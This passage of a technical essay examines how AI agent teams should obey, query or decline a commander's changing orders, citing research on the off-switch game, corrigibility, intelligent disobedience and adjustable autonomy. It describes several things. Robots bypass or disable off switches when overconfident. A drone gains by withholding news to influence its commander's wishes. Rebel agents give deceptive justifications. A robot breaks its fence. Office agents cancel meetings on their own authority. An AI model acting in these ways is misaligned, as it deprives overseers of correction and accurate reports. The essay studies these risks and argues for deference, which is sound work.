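Designers can also limit what an agent may decide by inference. An agent may infer the commander's intent to choose between readings that the words of an order allow, and to work out what else should change when the purpose changes, but not to replace the order. "Drone four, land now" has only one reasonable reading, so drone four should not stay in the air because of its theories about the coordinator's purpose. Whether it should land when there are people underneath is a question about obedience, which arises even when the drone has understood the order perfectly.

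## When should agents follow a new order, query it or decline it?

Drone four has understood the order to land, but it has also detected two people directly beneath it, whom the coordinator probably cannot see. The drone could follow the order, query it, or decline it and give the reason. Most people would want it to stay in the air until the two have moved. It is harder to write a rule that prevents this landing without also letting the drone reject the hospital order because it estimates that searching is more valuable.

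The disagreement is mostly about deference, which means following the commander's decision even when the agent's own estimate differs. An agent that always defers will carry out every mistaken order, but without any deference it would treat orders as optional.

### What obedience costs

Milli and colleagues measured that cost with a model of one person supervising one robot, which they call a supervision POMDP. (POMDP stands for partially observable Markov decision process, a standard model of step-by-step decisions by an agent that cannot observe everything relevant.) At each step the person orders an action, and the robot then performs either that action or another. The two share a reward:

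R(s, a) = θ · φ(s, a)

Here s is the situation, a is the action, φ lists the features that matter, and θ holds their weights, which only the person knows at the start. Most of the results are for a simplified version in which the robot's current action doesn't affect the situations it meets later.

If oₙ is the nth order and aₙ is what the robot does in response, two quantities describe the robot:

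Obedience: Oₙ = P(aₙ = oₙ)

Autonomy advantage: Δₙ = E[R(sₙ, aₙ) − R(sₙ, oₙ)]

The autonomy advantage is the extra reward the person can expect because the robot does not always obey. Suppose a robot follows nine out of ten orders and replaces the other, worth 1 point, with an action worth 5. Its obedience is 0.9 and its average autonomy advantage is 0.4 points per order.

Theorem 1 says that the best possible robot acts on its average estimate of θ, given all the orders so far, and that Δₙ ≥ 0 for this robot at every step. Theorem 3 says when such a robot should simply obey:

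π*(robot) = π(always obey) ⇔ π(person) = π*(person)

The best robot follows every order if and only if the person always gives the best order. If the person never errs, the robot can rule out every θ under which some order so far was a mistake. The latest order is the best action under every θ that remains, so it is also the best action under their average.

This reasoning fails when the commander's purpose changes, because the model keeps θ fixed. A coordinator who gives the best search orders for two hours and then the best delivery order has made no mistakes, but there may be no single θ under which all of those orders are best. If there is none, a robot built on this model has to attribute the mismatch to human error.

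Milli and colleagues offer a way for a robot to check whether its model leaves out something the person cares about. The robot always obeys its first ten orders. For each one, it works out whether it would have followed that order if it had received no others. If the answer is often no, the model is probably missing a feature, and the robot keeps obeying. In simulations, this check improved the results of robots whose models were missing features and did not harm the others' results.

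The check ends after ten orders, so it would miss a change of purpose two hours later. Designers could keep it running and also compare each order with earlier ones. An order that makes sense alone, but not alongside the previous twenty, suggests that the commander now wants something else. Missing features are also likely in a real mission, since commanders often change their minds because of something that no agent has observed, such as a hospital running out of blood. That strengthens the case for erring towards obedience.

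### Waiting for the commander's verdict

Agents also have to decide whether to act on their own plans or let the commander stop them. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) studies a robot with three options. It can act at once, bypassing the person. It can announce its plan and wait for the person to allow it or switch the robot off. Or it can switch itself off.

Suppose a ground robot plans to reach the hospital through a courtyard. With probability 0.7 the plan is worth +10 to the coordinator. With probability 0.3 it is worth −20, because the coordinator has promised the courtyard to the helicopters. If the coordinator always judges correctly, the options are worth:

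Acting at once: 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × (−20) = 1

Stopping: 0

Waiting: 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 0 = 7

Waiting is best because the coordinator blocks the plan exactly when it is bad. Real commanders make mistakes, so let q be the probability that the coordinator judges correctly, whether the plan is good or bad. The robot then carries out a good plan with probability q and a bad one with probability 1 − q:

Waiting: 0.7 × 10 × q + 0.3 × (−20) × (1 − q) = 13q − 6

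Waiting beats acting at once when q exceeds 7/13 (about 0.54), so the robot should wait even for a commander who is right only slightly more often than chance. The result changes quickly as the robot becomes surer of its plan.

| Robot's probability that the plan is good | Value of acting at once | Value of waiting for a perfect commander | How often the commander must be right for waiting to pay |
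|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 1 | 7 | 54% |
| 0.95 | 8.5 | 9.5 | 90% |
| 0.99 | 9.7 | 9.9 | 98% |

A robot that is 99% sure its own choice is right would bypass a commander who is right 97% of the time. If that confidence is misplaced, the robot will bypass the commander when it most needs correcting.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give a general formula for a robot whose estimate of the plan's value follows a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ². The benefit of waiting over the robot's best alternative is

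W = σ²k − |μ|c

where k is how steeply the person's chance of approving rises, on average, as the plan gets better, and c is the probability that the person overrules the robot's best guess. More uncertainty about the plan makes waiting more attractive. If the person approves at random, k is zero and waiting can only lose. Their example is a driverless car taking a toddler to preschool, which should not offer the toddler a big red off switch.

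Designers cannot fix this by making the robot doubt everything, because excessive doubt makes it less useful. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that robots produced the most value when their uncertainty matched the real uncertainty. They also assume that waiting carries no penalty. With a 2-point penalty for delay, the coordinator in the courtyard example has to be right 69% of the time instead of 54%, even before counting the harm to the rest of the team.

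Deference that rests on a calculation can therefore disappear when the inputs change. *The Veto Variable* (2026) lists several ways this can happen: the agent may be overconfident, the person may be too irrational, the agent may have started with a wrong model of the person, or it may be able to get the same information elsewhere. An agent with another source might disable the off switch, learn what it needs and then decide for itself. Drones have many other sources because they carry cameras and communicate with each other. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) similarly proves that a robot dealing with an imperfectly rational person will keep deferring only if it remains uncertain.

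Another approach is to build deference into the agent directly. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) shows that, in a version of the off-switch game, a small set of reward functions is enough to guarantee corrigibility, meaning that the agent lets people correct it or switch it off. In agent teams, it is sensible for an agent to use its own estimates to decide when to ask about a change of purpose, and then to follow the commander's answer.

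### When each side sees something the other cannot

Drone four can see the two people, while the coordinator knows why the drone has to land. The original off-switch game assumes that the person knows everything the robot knows. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) drops that assumption.

In one of their examples, a user wants an assistant to delete some files. The user knows whether the computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system, and the assistant knows whether its code is legacy or modern. All four combinations are equally likely. Legacy code is worth +3 on version 1.0 and −1 on version 2.0, where it fails harmlessly. Modern code is worth +5 on version 2.0 but −5 on version 1.0, because it crashes the machine. If the assistant always waits for permission, the user does best to approve only on version 2.0, for an average of 1.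 If the assistant runs legacy code at once and waits only with modern code, the average rises to 1.75. So even an assistant with exactly the same goals as the user can do better by not always waiting.

Garber and colleagues proved that an agent can always defer to a rational person who has all of the agent's information, and never needs to defer if it has all of the person's information. Between those extremes, telling the person more can mean that the agent should defer less. But if either side can pass on everything it has observed, the other can safely make the decision. Drone four should therefore send its thermal image with its question. "Confirm landing?" gives the coordinator no new information, and a hurried coordinator would probably say yes.

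### The earlier intent or the later one

Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, allow for people who change what they want. Their model, the Dynamic Reward Markov decision process or DR-MDP, has five parts:

⟨S, Θ, A, T, R_θ⟩

S is the set of situations, A the set of actions, and Θ the set of states of mind the person could be in, each with its own reward function R_θ. T(s′, θ′ | s, θ, a) is the probability of the next situation and state of mind. It depends on a, so the agent's own actions can change what the person wants.

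In their example, Alice asks an assistant to help her eat healthily and to refuse any later request for unhealthy food, then tells it to ignore that and order fast food. It is unclear whether the assistant should follow her earlier request or her later one. Command is simpler in this respect, because an institution has already decided that the commander's latest decision replaces earlier ones. But cases like Alice's still occur. A coordinator might say in the morning, "Nobody flies below thirty metres near the helicopter site, even if I ask for it later." If the coordinator, now tired, asks for a lower flight there at midnight, the agent should point to the morning's instruction and require a deliberate step to lift it.

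A larger problem is that an agent may score better by influencing what the commander wants. Carroll and colleagues compared eight objectives that designers might choose and found flaws in all of them. Five are easy to apply to a mission.

| Objective | Which intent judges the agent's actions | Risk during a mission |
|---|---|---|
| Initial reward | The intent at the start | The agent serves a stale intent, and may steer the commander back to it |
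| Real-time reward | The intent at the time of each action | The agent steers the commander towards purposes that are easy to satisfy |
| Final reward | The intent at the end | Earlier objections count for nothing, so steering pays even better |
| Myopic reward | The current intent, looking only one step ahead | The agent plans badly, and quick forms of steering still pay |
| ParetoUD | Every intent the commander could come to have | The agent may act only if all of them prefer the result to inaction, which often means doing nothing |

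Real-time reward can favour a drone that withholds news from its commander, even though it looks closest to what commanders want. Suppose a team earns 10 points an hour for searching while the coordinator wants search, and 4 points an hour for deliveries while the coordinator wants delivery. With three hours left, a drone picks up the hospital's call for blood. If it passes the call on, the coordinator will switch the mission to delivery and the team will earn 12 points. If it stays silent, the team will earn 30. The same scoring would reward a drone for being behind a hill, out of radio contact, whenever new orders are likely. Carroll and colleagues proved for a simple class of cases that an agent maximising real-time reward over a long enough period will change a person's wishes if the changed wishes allow a higher average reward.

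These are proofs and toy examples, so they show that the incentive exists but not how often trained agents act on it. Their definition of influence also fits command poorly. It compares the agent with one that does nothing, so if doing nothing includes saying nothing, the silent drone has influenced nobody. Yet commanders need agents to influence them by reporting facts. Designers could specify which events every drone must report, instead of leaving that choice to the part of the agent that maximises reward, and compare logs of what each drone received and sent.

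### Grounds for declining

A commander can predict what a strictly obedient team will do, but that team would land drone four on the two people. The Army's disciplined initiative lets subordinates depart from an order to serve the commander's intent, and *R-HTN* (2026) builds something similar into a planning program. Its agents have standing directives, and when a command would break one, they look for another way to achieve what the user wants. The drone might land in the next field, for example.

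The term "intelligent disobedience" comes from guide dogs, which refuse to step into the road when a car is coming. *Artificial Intelligent Disobedience* (Mirsky, 2025) describes five steps for an agent. It keeps standing objectives such as the person's safety, interprets the immediate order, infers the plan behind it, checks that plan against both the order and the standing objectives, and mediates if they conflict. Mediation can mean proposing an alternative, asking for clarification or overriding the order. The agent can also mediate early. For example, a guide robot might suggest another route when the next turn is safe but leads to a crossing that its handler cannot manage.

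Mirsky also includes a warehouse robot that breaks through its fence to carry explosives away from a fire. Agents should need much stronger grounds to break a limit like this than to withhold an action, as a dog does when it stands still. The commander can usually overrule an agent that declines to move, or send another, but if a robot breaks out after misjudging the fire, nobody may be able to undo the result.

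Withholding an action can also go wrong. *The Intelligent Disobedience Game* (Hornig and Mirsky, 2026) models a leader who proposes actions and a follower who obeys or refuses. The leader can tell which actions reach the goal, but only the follower can tell harmful actions from merely unhelpful ones. The follower gains a point for refusing a harmful action and loses one for refusing any other. If a safe route to the goal exists, the best strategies reach the goal, even though the follower earns nothing for getting there. But the game contains "safety traps", in which the follower can refuse harmful proposals for ever and the leader never reaches the goal. A drone that keeps refusing to land on people while its battery runs down is in something like a safety trap, and rewarding each correct refusal would make the problem worse. The game assumes that the environment never changes.

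Research on "rebel agents" takes the broadest view. Alexandra Coman and Héctor Muñoz-Avila defined a rebel agent as one that may refuse a goal or plan that conflicts with its own motivation. Aha and Coman's *The AI Rebellion* argued that protest and refusal by AI agents could support safety and ethics, and also "self-actualization, solidarity, and social justice". *AI Rebel Agents* (Coman and Aha, 2018) discusses agents that justify their rebellion "either sincerely or deceptively", though no commander could work with agents that lie about their reasons. *The Ideal Rebellion* (Boggs, Dannenhauer and colleagues, 2018) notes that the ability to rebel matters when an agent's information or motivations differ from its supervisor's. A commander wants to hear when an agent has different information, but a team that shares its commander's purpose should not have different motivations, and its designers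 need to fix them if it does.

*Moral Rebel Agents* (Muñoz-Avila, Aha and Rizzo, 2026) compared several of these approaches in 1,000 simulated rescues. Each rescue had five victims on a 20-by-20 grid, and the user assigned one victim to a rescue vehicle that could carry two. Any victim the vehicle did not reach within 45 time units was lost. Entering a hazard zone broke a rule. The table shows how often each agent rescued the assigned victim when hazards did not slow it down.

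| Agent | Diverts to other victims | Avoids hazard zones | Protects the assigned rescue | Assigned victim rescued |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amoral (strictly obedient) | No | No | Not needed | 100% |
| Utilitarian | Yes | No | No | 63% |
| Deontic | No | Yes | Not needed | 81% |
| Utilitarian-deontic | Yes | Yes | No | 51% |
| Dutiful | Yes | Yes | Yes | 81% |

The dutiful agent diverts only if it can still reach the assigned victim in time. It rescued an average of 1.54 people, against 1.36 for an otherwise similar agent that could abandon its assignment whenever its own calculation favoured someone else. The latter agent did worse on both measures. The rule against hazard zones accounts for the fall from 100% to 81%. When hazards did slow the vehicle down, the strictly obedient agent dropped to 73%, below the dutiful agent.

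The assigned victim never changed in these simulations. If the user had reassigned the vehicle halfway through, a dutiful agent would have needed a way to drop its original commitment. Otherwise, it would have kept protecting an intent the user no longer had.

Taken together, this work supports a fairly narrow right to decline. An agent can withhold an action when it has evidence of serious harm that the commander probably hasn't seen, if it immediately tells the commander and offers another way to achieve the purpose. If the agent only disagrees about which purpose matters most, it should report the disagreement or ask about the order, but not refuse.

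### Unlawful orders

Soldiers must refuse a plainly criminal order, such as one to kill prisoners, even if the commander repeats it or provides new information. It is less obvious how a machine should treat orders that break the law in lesser ways.

*Towards Responsibly Non-Compliant Machines* (Slavkovik, Farrell and colleagues, 2026) argues that a machine should always give reasons for refusing and that people should be able to override some refusals. It proposes the following rules.

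| Reason for refusing | Can the user override it? |
|---|---|
| The machine cannot do it | No |
| Danger to the user | Yes |
| Danger to the surroundings, including other people | No |
| Damage to the machine | In an emergency |
| Unethical, antisocial or illegal | Yes |
| Inefficient | In an emergency |

To override a refusal, the user has to show authorisation and accept liability. One example helps explain the rule on illegal orders, which may look surprising. In it, a robot taxi refuses to make an illegal U-turn for a passenger who needs to get to hospital. Slavkovik and colleagues do not let the user override refusals that protect people at risk nearby because those people, unlike the user, have no say in the matter.

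Two of these rules conflict when a commander orders an agent to fire on prisoners. The stricter rule should take precedence, since the commander's accepting liability does not protect the prisoners. But lawful attacks also endanger people near the machine, so an armed drone that applied the stricter rule literally would refuse every attack. It would need to distinguish lawful from unlawful harm, which often depends on facts it cannot check, such as whether soldiers are firing from a building.

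For that reason, designers cannot rely on an agent's refusal as the main protection against unlawful orders. They can program a few absolute prohibitions for clear cases. In doubtful cases, the agent can delay acting, refer the order to a second person with legal authority, and record who approved it. An agent's failure to object does not show that an order was lawful, and commanders should not be able to cite it as a defence.

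### Saying no in a useful way

*When Robots Say No* (Kuzmenko and Shvai, 2025) introduces the Empathic Ethical Disobedience benchmark, a simulation in which a human partner gives a robot commands of uncertain risk. The robot can comply, ask for clarification, propose an alternative, or refuse. It can refuse plainly, with an explanation, with empathy, or while suggesting something safer. Asking for clarification halves the noise in the robot's estimate of the risk. The simulation also tracks the partner's trust, using formulas that the researchers fitted to a survey.

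In one paper, agents trained by trial and error were scored on the share of risky commands that the robot carried out and that led to harm. A robot that always complied scored 70%. The trained agents scored between 1.3% and 1.9% with the kinds of partner they had met in training. With unfamiliar partners and noisier conditions, they scored between 8.3% and 11.4%, although they refused far more often. The lowest rates in each setting, 1.3% and 8.3%, came from blocking compliance outright when risk was high. The paper's abstract says that this method eliminates unsafe compliance, which these rates contradict. The measure leaves out risky commands that the robot obeyed without causing harm.

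Removing agents' options to clarify an order or propose an alternative hurt more than any other change. Among familiar partners, harm rose from 1.7% to 5.0%. The F1 score, which measures how well an agent's refusals match the cases that justified one (1 is perfect), fell from 0.81 to 0.46. Without these options, an agent has to either obey or refuse every doubtful order, and it does both badly.

In the survey, 54 people read ten short scenarios and rated the robot's response. On a scale from 1 to 7, trust averaged 2.84 when the robot complied, 6.11 when it refused with empathy and 6.20 when it refused and offered a safer alternative. Every request was clearly risky, so the survey did not measure how people react when a robot refuses a safe one. Most participants were aged 18 to 24 and lived in Ukraine, and none was acting as a commander. A commander would probably be less forgiving of a team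 that declined a good order.

### Who is in command?

The discussion so far has assumed one commander, whose identity is certain and who answers queries. In emergencies, several people often give orders, and Hadfield-Menell and colleagues left the case of a second human to future work. Suppose the coordinator orders the ground robots down the hospital road and a fire officer tells them to stay off it. Slavkovik and colleagues report that Gordon Briggs and Matthias Scheutz proposed tests for accepting an order, including whether the robot's social role obliges it to obey. For a team, applying this test means recording in advance who has authority over what. If the coordinator controls the purpose and the fire officer controls which roads are open, the two orders do not conflict, and the robots should find another road.

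If both people have authority over the same decision, the agents can keep to the stricter limit for the moment and ask both people, or whoever outranks them, one question. The agents should not average the two people's wishes, since sending half of the robots could satisfy neither, or choose the order that suits their own estimate.

A handover can change the intent without anyone saying so. When the night coordinator replaces the day coordinator, the stated purpose and limits remain in force until the new commander changes them. What the agents have learned about the day coordinator's unstated preferences is much weaker evidence about the night coordinator's, so they should rely on it less and, for a while, treat a change of purpose as more likely. They can also read out the current purpose and limits to the new commander, who may not know, for example, that the ban on flying over the gasworks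 is still active.

An impostor might claim to be the night coordinator during the handover. Intent inference gives little protection, because an impostor who understands the mission will send orders that a real commander could plausibly give. The agents need to verify identity separately, such as with a cryptographic signature, and the outgoing commander or a superior should confirm the transfer.

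The courtyard example gives a rough idea of how much forgery an agent can tolerate. If the real coordinator is right 95% of the time and an enemy always sends the wrong answer, waiting for a reply stops being worthwhile once the enemy sends more than about 43% of the replies. Accepting unsigned orders to stop can also be dangerous, because an enemy could then halt the whole team with one message, and a rescue robot that halts may leave someone under the rubble. Where pausing is safe, a brief pause while the agents check the sender is a reasonable compromise.

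Sometimes nobody answers at all. Mirsky describes Electric Elves, an early system of office assistants that rescheduled meetings and coordinated tasks when their users were unavailable. A wrongly moved meeting is easy to put right, so acting without an answer was a reasonable default there. A drone can wait for a limited time and then act on its best estimate. In the courtyard example, let r be the probability that a perfect commander replies before the deadline, and let d be the cost of the delay. Waiting and then acting if no reply comes is worth

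7r + 1 × (1 − r) − d

which is more than the 1 point for acting at once when 6r exceeds d. With an even chance of a reply, the robot should wait if the delay costs less than 3 points.

A robot that asks about its plan must not take silence as approval. If the radio has failed, no answer will come whether the plan is good or bad, so the robot has no more reason to trust its plan at the deadline for a reply than when it asked. Commanders can decide beforehand what a robot may do without an answer. For example, a search drone could keep searching and a ground robot could finish a delivery, but neither should start anything irreversible.

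## How can a whole team switch to a new order and stay coordinated?

Suppose all eight machines in the earthquake are willing to switch from searching to delivering supplies. The switch can still fail, because each machine has to receive the order, understand it and act on it in time. If each does so with probability 0.95, independently of the others, the probability that all eight do is

0.95⁸ ≈ 0.66

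In nearly all of the other 34% of cases, the team splits, with some agents acting on the new order and others on the old one. Exactly one agent misses the order 28% of the time, and two or more miss it about 6% of the time. The team would stay coordinated if all eight missed the order, but that almost never happens.

If the coordinator repeats the order once, the probability that an agent misses both transmissions is 0.05² = 0.0025. The probability that all eight agents receive the order rises to 0.9975⁸, or about 98%. Larger teams need more repeats to reach the same probability.

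| Agents in the team | Order sent once | Sent twice | Sent three times |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 90% | 99.5% | 99.98% |
| 8 | 66% | 98% | 99.9% |
| 40 | 13% | 90% | 99.5% |

These figures hold only if the misses are independent. Bursts of static might be roughly independent from one transmission to the next, but a drone behind a hill will miss the repeat for the same reason it missed the original. Repeating the order also does little to help an agent that received all of it but misunderstood it.

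### Why no procedure can guarantee a joint switch

In the coordinated attack problem, two generals camp on separate hills and can win only if they attack together. They communicate by messengers, whom the enemy may capture, and neither will attack without hearing from the other. Jim Gray formalised the problem in 1978. According to *An Epistemic Analysis of Random Coordinated Attack* (2026), it was the first problem in distributed computing to be proved unsolvable.

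The usual proof is by contradiction. Suppose some procedure always works, and consider the case in which the generals attack after the fewest delivered messages. Say the last of these messages went from general A to general B. If the enemy captures that messenger and any who set out later, A still receives the same messages as before, so A still attacks. B must then attack too, or the procedure has failed. But the generals have then attacked after one fewer delivered message, which contradicts the assumption that the original case had the fewest. Acknowledgements don't help, because whoever sends the last one can't be sure it arrived.

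Halpern and Moses (1990) explained the result using common knowledge. A fact is common knowledge when everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on without end. In *Knowledge and common knowledge in a distributed environment*, they proved that under any correct procedure, the generals attack only when it is common knowledge that they are attacking. They also proved, as *Common knowledge revisited* recounts, that when delivery is not guaranteed, a fact can become common knowledge only if it would have done so without any messages.

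The theorem rules out a guarantee, but a team can still make a split very unlikely. With many orders, a split also does little harm. If two drones go on searching for ten minutes after the others have started on deliveries, the team loses a little time. A split is dangerous when the old and new behaviour conflict. For example, if all the drones are flying in one direction along a narrow corridor above the river and the coordinator orders them to reverse, a drone that has reversed could collide with one that has not.

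### What teams can use instead

The corridor can be made safe by combining acknowledgements, an agreed switch time and a safe default:

1. One agent, the team's leader, broadcasts "Order 15: reverse the corridor at 14:20" and repeats it until every drone has acknowledged it.
2. Once it has all the acknowledgements, the leader broadcasts "go" and repeats that until 14:20.
3. Drones that have received "go" reverse at 14:20. Any drone that acknowledged the order but has not received "go" leaves the corridor before 14:20 and hovers beside it until it learns which way the traffic is flowing.

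If the leader has sent "go", every drone knows about 14:20, so each one either reverses or leaves the corridor. If some drone never acknowledged, the leader does not send "go", and the drones that did acknowledge leave the corridor, so only traffic in the old direction remains. The drones therefore avoid meeting head-on whichever messages get lost, as long as their clocks agree and they have somewhere to hover. Unlike the generals, who can only attack or stay put, the drones can hover outside the corridor, which is compatible with both the old order and the new one. The theorem still rules out a guarantee that all the drones will reverse together.

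A later switch time leaves room for more repeats, but the hospital has to wait longer. The safe default also depends on the task. A drone with a full battery can hover, but a ground robot on a road that ambulances use should pull over before it stops.

The number on the order remains useful after the switch. Each agent follows the highest-numbered order it has received and includes that number in its routine status messages. When a drone comes out from behind the hill still reporting order 14, any teammate on order 15 can see the mismatch and pass on the new order. The coordinator's screen can also use these messages to show that six agents are on order 15 and two were on order 14 when last heard from. If a delayed copy of order 14 arrives after order 15, an agent can ignore it. Each order should state which earlier ones it replaces, or an agent might mistake an added task for a change of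 purpose. A reported number shows only that the order arrived, so agents should also say what they plan to do.

### Joint intentions and STEAM

These procedures deal with a single switch. Agents also need a general rule for when to tell each other that a plan has changed. The best-known one comes from Philip Cohen and Hector Levesque's theory of joint intentions, which Tambe turned into working software called STEAM in *Towards Flexible Teamwork*. In Cohen and Levesque's example, drivers in ordinary traffic coordinate by obeying signs and lights, but drivers in a convoy share a goal, so one who turns off without warning has let the others down.

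The theory defines a joint persistent goal, JPG(Θ, p, q), where Θ is the team, p is what it wants to achieve and q is the condition that makes p worth achieving. The team has this goal if

- its members all believe that p is not yet true, and each knows that the others believe it too;
- they all want p to become true, and know this about each other;
- each stays committed to p until the whole team believes that p is achieved, unachievable or irrelevant.

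An agent that privately discovers that a team goal is no longer worth pursuing may stop pursuing it, but must then make sure its teammates know. When a commander's intent shifts, the important case is a goal that has become irrelevant. Suppose drones are searching every sector because the coordinator wants survivors found before anything else. If the coordinator then puts the hospital first, the reason for the search is gone. A drone that hears this cannot simply leave for the depot, because it must still tell every drone that may not have heard.

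Tambe built STEAM after a series of failures in 1995 and 1996 with simulated helicopter pilots in a military training system. One commander agent finished a fight and flew home, leaving its company at the battle position. Another pilot agent processed its orders before the others did and left without them. When a scout crashed into a hillside, the others waited indefinitely for its report. Some agents lost instructions that the commander sent while the agents were busy. The programmers had written separate coordination plans for individual situations, and every new exercise exposed a situation that the plans didn't cover.

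In STEAM, the team leader broadcasts a task and repeats it if the replies do not come in time. Each member broadcasts its commitment in turn, and nobody starts until all have done so. An agent can end the task only by telling the team, and the same message includes any information needed for the next task. For example, a pilot agent that spots a tank on the route tells the others to abandon the flight plan and includes the tank's position so they can avoid it.

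STEAM also records how the task depends on each member. If the task needs both scouts and attackers, losing the only scouts makes it unachievable. The team then looks for someone who can take over without dropping another critical job. If nobody can, the company flies back to base. Returning to base is also a team task, so no agent does it without informing the others.

Announcing everything would flood the radio, so an agent works out whether a message is worth its cost. It speaks if

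τ × M > c

where τ is the probability that some teammate does not already know, M is the harm from the resulting miscoordination, and c is the cost of the message. Suppose drone one has heard the hospital order. The probability that at least one of the other seven missed it is 1 − 0.95⁷, or about 0.30. If M is 20 and c is 1, the expected harm is 6, so the drone should relay the order. After that relay, everyone has had two independent chances to hear, and τ falls to about 0.017. The expected harm is now 0.35, so a second relay would not be worth sending.

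An agent may also be unsure whether the task is really over, perhaps because it caught only half of a message. With δ as the probability that the task is over and N as the nuisance of a false alarm, the condition becomes

δ × τ × M > c + (1 − δ) × N

For δ = 0.3 and N = 5, the left side is 1.8 and the right side is 4.5, so the drone should not tell everyone to stop searching. It can instead send a milder STEAM message to warn them that the task may be in jeopardy without ending it.

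Tambe compared a team using this rule with a "cautious" team that always communicated and a "reckless" one that rarely did. With four helicopters and six variations in radio channels, visibility and other conditions, the team using the rule and the cautious team always completed the mission, but the cautious team sent 10 to 20 times as many messages. With more than six helicopters, the cautious team could no longer run in real time. The reckless team got stuck on the way or at the battle position. In a separate transport mission, the reckless team succeeded with only one or two messages, but it failed when Tambe made the transport helicopters arrive late.

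STEAM has limits when a team's purpose changes. To estimate τ, it assumes that nearby teammates can see what the agent sees, which is reasonable when the information is the sighting of a tank but not when it is a commander's change of mind. The calculation also assumes that sent messages arrive. Tambe acknowledges that reaching mutual belief over an unreliable channel is notoriously hard and leaves the problem for future work. When members disagree, STEAM lets the leader's choice stand, so the whole team would follow a leader who is acting on an outdated intent.

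### A change of order, step by step

Suppose drone one leads the team, drone two is hovering over the possible survivor, and drones five and six are behind the hill. The coordinator sends the hospital order to all units. Drone one asks once for the whole team, "Does this end the search, and should drone two stay with its heat signal?" The coordinator replies that the search is over, but no drone should leave a person it has found.

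Drone one then broadcasts order 15. The order replaces the search, keeps the ban on flying near the helicopter landing site, and gives each machine a job. The ground robots will carry the supplies, drones three and four will carry small packages, and drone five will scout the road ahead of the ground robots. Drone two will stay where it is until a rescue crew arrives. Five machines confirm, but drones five and six do not reply.

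Most of this work doesn't depend on the two drones behind the hill, so waiting for all eight team members to confirm would delay the hospital's blood unnecessarily. STEAM lets part of a team form its own joint commitment, so the ground robots can start loading as soon as both have confirmed. They need a scout, but drone five may not have received that assignment. Drone four takes over and announces the change so that drone five doesn't duplicate the work later. Drone three climbs until it has a line of sight over the hill and relays the order.

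Meanwhile, drones five and six have been searching under order 14, which does no harm. When they report that they are on order 14, drone three sends them order 15 and tells them the scout has changed. They confirm and pass on which streets they found blocked. The team is split for perhaps ten minutes, but the coordinator can see this on the screen and no task depends on the missing drones.

### Waiting for the commander while the team waits for you

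Drone one's question got a quick answer, but when the commander is busy, one agent's wait can hold up everyone else. *Towards Adjustable Autonomy for the Real World* (Scerri, Pynadath and Tambe, 2002) studied this problem with Electric Elves, the office assistants that Mirsky describes. Each member of a research group had a software agent called Friday, which rescheduled meetings, volunteered its user for presentations and ordered lunch.

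The first version of Friday learned from examples when to make a decision and when to transfer control to its user. After asking, it waited until the user answered, while colleagues sat in the meeting room with no news. The researchers added a five-minute limit, after which Friday acted alone. One Friday then cancelled the group's weekly research meeting because the limit expired, and another volunteered Tambe for a presentation he did not want to give. A third postponed a meeting almost 50 times, five minutes at a time. Friday also cancelled a meeting with the division director because it had generalised too far from its examples.

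Scerri and colleagues concluded that a one-off choice between asking and acting doesn't work in a team. An agent that asks and waits keeps its teammates waiting too if no answer comes, and one that acts alone may make a bad decision just to stay on schedule. They replaced the choice with a transfer-of-control strategy, a planned sequence of steps written with three letters. A means the agent tries to decide, H means it hands the decision to the human, and D means it changes the arrangements with the team, usually to buy time. Under the strategy ADAH, the agent first tries to decide. If it can't, it tells its teammates there will be a delay, tries again, and finally asks the human. H(5)A means the agent asks the human, waits up to five minutes, and then decides alone.

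The value of a strategy is the quality of the eventual decision, minus the cost of the time the team spends waiting, averaged over when an answer might come:

EU = ∫ P(t) × [EQ(t) − W(t)] dt

P(t) is the probability density of getting a decision at time t, EQ(t) is the expected quality of that decision, and W(t) is the penalty for waiting until then. A D step has its own penalty but slows the growth of W.

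Suppose the ground robots don't know whether blood or dressings should go on the first run, and hospital porters are waiting outside to unload. The coordinator's decision is worth 10 points and the robots' own guess is worth 4. In each five-minute period, the coordinator answers with probability 0.5, and for simplicity any answer comes at the end of the period. Keeping the porters waiting loses 1 point in the first five minutes and 6 in the next five, when patients need them elsewhere. The robots can tell the porters to come back later, which loses 1 point but reduces the loss in the second five minutes from 6 points to 1.

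| Strategy | What the robots do | Expected value |
|---|---|---|
| A | Decide at once | 4 |
| H(5)A | Ask, wait five minutes, then decide | 6 |
| H(10)A | Ask, wait ten minutes, then decide | 4.5 |
| H(5)DH(5)A | Ask, wait five minutes, postpone the porters, wait five more, then decide | 6.5 |

Postponing the porters is worthwhile as long as the resulting loss is less than 2. Scerri and colleagues proved more generally that an agent should eventually take the decision back if the expected loss from further waiting at some point exceeds the advantage of the human's judgement over its own. If that expected loss never rises, the agent should leave the decision with the human indefinitely. A delay is most valuable when the human is moderately likely to answer, because a human who hardly ever answers will not use the extra time and one who answers quickly does not need it. The best number of delays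 depends on the situation.

Friday chose among strategies during operation using a Markov decision process, a model that lists the situations an agent can be in, the actions it can take in each, how likely each outcome is and how valuable it is. For a meeting, the situation included who currently had the decision, whether that person had answered, the time left, the user's location and what the other attendees expected. Each meeting had 2,800 such situations, and a standard algorithm found the action with the best long-run value in each. For example, Friday might ask its user, wait, and postpone the meeting by 15 minutes if the user was still in the office. The model effectively ruled out a fourth postponement. Users could also forbid or require particular actions, such as moving a meeting to lunchtime.

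Ten people used the system from June to December 2000, and the agents monitored nearly 700 meetings. For most users, about half of the meetings were delayed or cancelled, and the agents usually made at least half of those delays on their own. None of the serious mistakes happened again. This is encouraging, but the researchers were among the users and did not run the old and new versions side by side. Some people also began arriving early in case their agent decided they were late.

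The calculated value of each strategy depended on the situation, so a single fixed strategy would not be adequate. For a small meeting with the user in the office, the value was 14.8 for deciding at once, −277 for asking and waiting indefinitely, and 41.9 for asking before deciding. For a large meeting in which the user had a passive role and was away from the department, asking before deciding was worth no more than deciding at once. In a separate test with randomly generated groups of 3 to 25 decision makers, the best strategy transferred control more than once in 70% of cases.

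Scerri and colleagues also varied the penalties in the model and counted the situations in which Friday would ask its user. As the penalty to the team for changing the schedule grew, that number rose and then fell. Friday could postpone a meeting without asking when the penalty was small, because there was little risk of a serious error, and could confidently rule out a change without asking when the penalty was very large.

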